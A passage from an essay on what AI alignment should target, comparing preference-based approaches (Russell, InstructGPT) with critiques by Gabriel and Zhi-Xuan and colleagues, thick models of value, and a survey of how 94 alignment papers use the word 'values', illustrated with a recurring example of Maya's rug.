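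The program should ask unless the interruption would make her worse off by more than 6 units. If the probability that she wanted to sell were 1, asking would have no benefit. The calculation assumes that her answer matches what she wants.

Russell uses "preferences" broadly, to cover everything a person might care about, including the distant future. His target is therefore much closer to a total evaluation than to a record of purchases. Its advantage is that programmers don't have to settle which values are correct before they build anything, and Maya, not the programmer, determines what the machine should do for her. This may be enough for many tasks. A program that followed her total ranking would sell the rug, as she did. It would also need information about her attachment to the rug to predict that she might like a photograph of it.

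Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that Russell himself recognises several difficulties, including conflicts between people, antisocial preferences and preferences that change. His critics think these problems call for a different target.

### Gabriel's objections

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several possible targets for alignment, including instructions, preferences, interests and values. Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have practical advantages, since a machine can observe behaviour and respond to it in real time. But the same behaviour is consistent with many reward functions, and it gives little evidence of what people prefer in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies.

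He also doubts that revealed preferences have the authority to determine what a machine should do. People prefer things that harm them, sometimes because of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others live, and some of these are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may also want less because they have learned to expect less. If a woman has never asked for an education because nobody in her village would give her one, a machine that served her preferences would help keep her uneducated.

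We could try to correct for this by using the preferences Maya would have if she were rational and informed. Gabriel objects that we would then have to filter what we observe, and that a rational, informed person can still want to hurt somebody. Serving people's interests instead would prevent much of the harm, but stealing could be in Maya's interest. He concludes that AI should follow principles based on people's beliefs about value, which can combine a person's wishes with limits that protect others.

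Gabriel uses "values" to mean what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted, so part of his argument concerns more than whether a machine has learned a person's values correctly. A machine could learn exactly what Max values and help him admire himself all day, but it might still not be doing what it ought to do.

Gabriel admits that his proposal has two major difficulties: specifying the principles and deciding who has the right to choose them. Learning from preferences doesn't completely avoid the second difficulty because, as he points out, someone still has to decide whose behaviour the machine learns from and whether to exclude people who behave badly.

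### Preference as a thin concept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist". They identify it with four claims, and say that most alignment methods assume at least two of them:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and we should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
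- An AI system aligned with one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

The criticism most relevant to values is that preference is a thin concept. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Honesty, beauty and health are thick concepts, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. We can't tell whether Maya would sell her grandmother's letters just from knowing that she refused 300 dollars for the rug. If we also know that she treasures the rug because of her grandmother, we can guess that she wouldn't.

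Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a utility function has to rank or tie every pair of options. Suppose Maya can't decide between the rug and 400 dollars. If she valued the two equally, she would take 410 dollars over the rug. If she still can't decide, then she neither ranks the rug and the 400 dollars nor considers them tied, so no pair of numbers represents her attitude correctly. A model fitted to her eventual choice wouldn't show that she had been unable to rank them.

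Reward functions also usually add up separate rewards for each state and action. It may be fine for Maya to hand the rug to a buyer on Friday, unless she promised it to her cousin on Monday. A reward function can give these two cases different rewards only if the description of Friday's state includes Monday's promise, so the designer has to know in advance that promises matter.

Scanlon raised a related problem when he argued that friendship is a counterexample to the view that value requires only that we promote it. If valuing friendship meant producing as much of it as possible, Maya should drop one old friend whenever this would gain her two new ones. *Value and Friendship* (2006) replies that promotion can accommodate friendship if what happens to a person's friends has more value, from her point of view, than what happens to strangers. A reward function could include such weights. So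 the example doesn't prove that maximising is the wrong model, but it does show that whether the model fits depends heavily on what the function describes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by separate concepts, combines these evaluations where she can, and then decides. Maya might compare keeping the rug with selling it by family connection and by money, and she may or may not be able to trade one off against the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards.

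This model has more parts to estimate than a single utility function, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone might not provide enough information to estimate them. They also acknowledge that any representation of preferences has to trade expressiveness against ease of use. Someone would also have to organise the negotiations and decide who counts as a stakeholder. Their article covers many topics with deliberately brief arguments, so it is better evidence that preferences leave something out than that the alternative works.

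### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the criticism into a research programme. They argue that preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. They don't think written principles such as "be helpful" solve the problem, because these don't specify what helpfulness involves or how it relates to other values. Gabriel is also a co-author of this paper, so these three sources are not independent.

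They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and represent how values relate to one another. Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and others developed. A language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some participants began by saying that the Bible forbids abortion, but after reflection they attended to things like whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience.

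Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation. The researchers combine these judgments into a graph to find the values the group considers wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

That is encouraging evidence that people accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that they live by the values it finds. The interviewer may also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said on their own from suggestions they accepted. Their example interview has the same problem.

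The restriction on what counts as a value can also be disputed. The method treats "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological statement and looks for a value behind it. A believer could object that obeying scripture is her value, and that the interview replaced it with something easier for others to accept. Rafael's interest in football might not qualify either, since he wouldn't call it wise. Edelman and colleagues say that they constrain only the form of values and leave their content open, but in these cases the form affects which content is accepted. They also describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

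Because preference data can't distinguish a value from an addiction, people can use it without deciding which of a person's wants should count. Anyone who builds a thick model has to make that decision, and people will disagree about it.

### What 94 alignment papers assume

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how researchers use the word "values". They chose four influential papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, including the one that introduced InstructGPT. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four and sorted them by citation count. After discarding papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, they kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

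| What the papers do | Share |
|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Base values on principles | 9% |
| Use some form of utility maximisation | 87% |
| Do not say which group's values they mean | 91% |

These results suggest that many researchers in this literature move from preferences to values without defending the step. But all four starting papers are about training systems with human preferences or closely related methods, so the papers that cite them are especially likely to use preferences. The 82 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for alignment research as a whole. The sample also ends in 2024, and Smart and colleagues don't claim that it is complete.

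Some of the answers are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report average agreement between readers of around 85 per cent, but the figures in their table of 15 questions average about 70 per cent. Readers agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, and 75 per cent on whether it defined values. They agreed only 53 per cent of the time on whether its account of values was thin or thick, so the finding that just 3 per cent of papers gave thick descriptions is weak evidence.

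Their figures on the people who supplied preferences are also inconsistent. They say that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23 per cent, about 126 papers would have had human raters.

A developer can fit scores to labels without believing that the scores describe what people care about. Smart and colleagues therefore go too far when they also argue that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to a view of values as individual, static and reducible to a single scale. For example, they quote one of the four starting papers, in which the InstructGPT researchers say that they aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

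### Claims that current methods can support

The wording of the InstructGPT paper is a good model for what developers can claim. Developers can use held-out data to show that a reward model predicts the labels of similar people who follow similar instructions. They can ask people to compare the outputs of the trained system and an earlier one to show that those people favour the trained system. If they also check the labellers' beliefs, vary the instructions and repeat the questions, they can sometimes claim to have learned how a particular group ranks certain kinds of answers.

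A claim to have learned what people value would need evidence on the other parts of valuing. For Maya's rug, a researcher could look at:

- Reasons: if Maya learned that the rug had never belonged to her grandmother, would she care less about it?
- Emotions: does she miss it after selling it, and does missing it seem appropriate to her?
- Substitutes: would she give it up without a sense of loss for something equally warm and handsome? Kubala uses this test to identify things we value only as a means.
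- Persistence: does she still care about it a year later, when she is no longer short of money?
- Endorsement: if she reads the model's description of what matters to her, does she accept it, and what does she correct?

None of these tests is decisive alone. Rafael, for example, would reject the statement that football is worthwhile, though he gets frustrated during matches and thinks his frustration is appropriate. But if a model predicted the results of all five tests for people outside its training data, its developers would have much better grounds for saying that it had learned something about what those people value. To extend the claim to human values, they would have to repeat the tests in communities that live differently and report where the answers differ.
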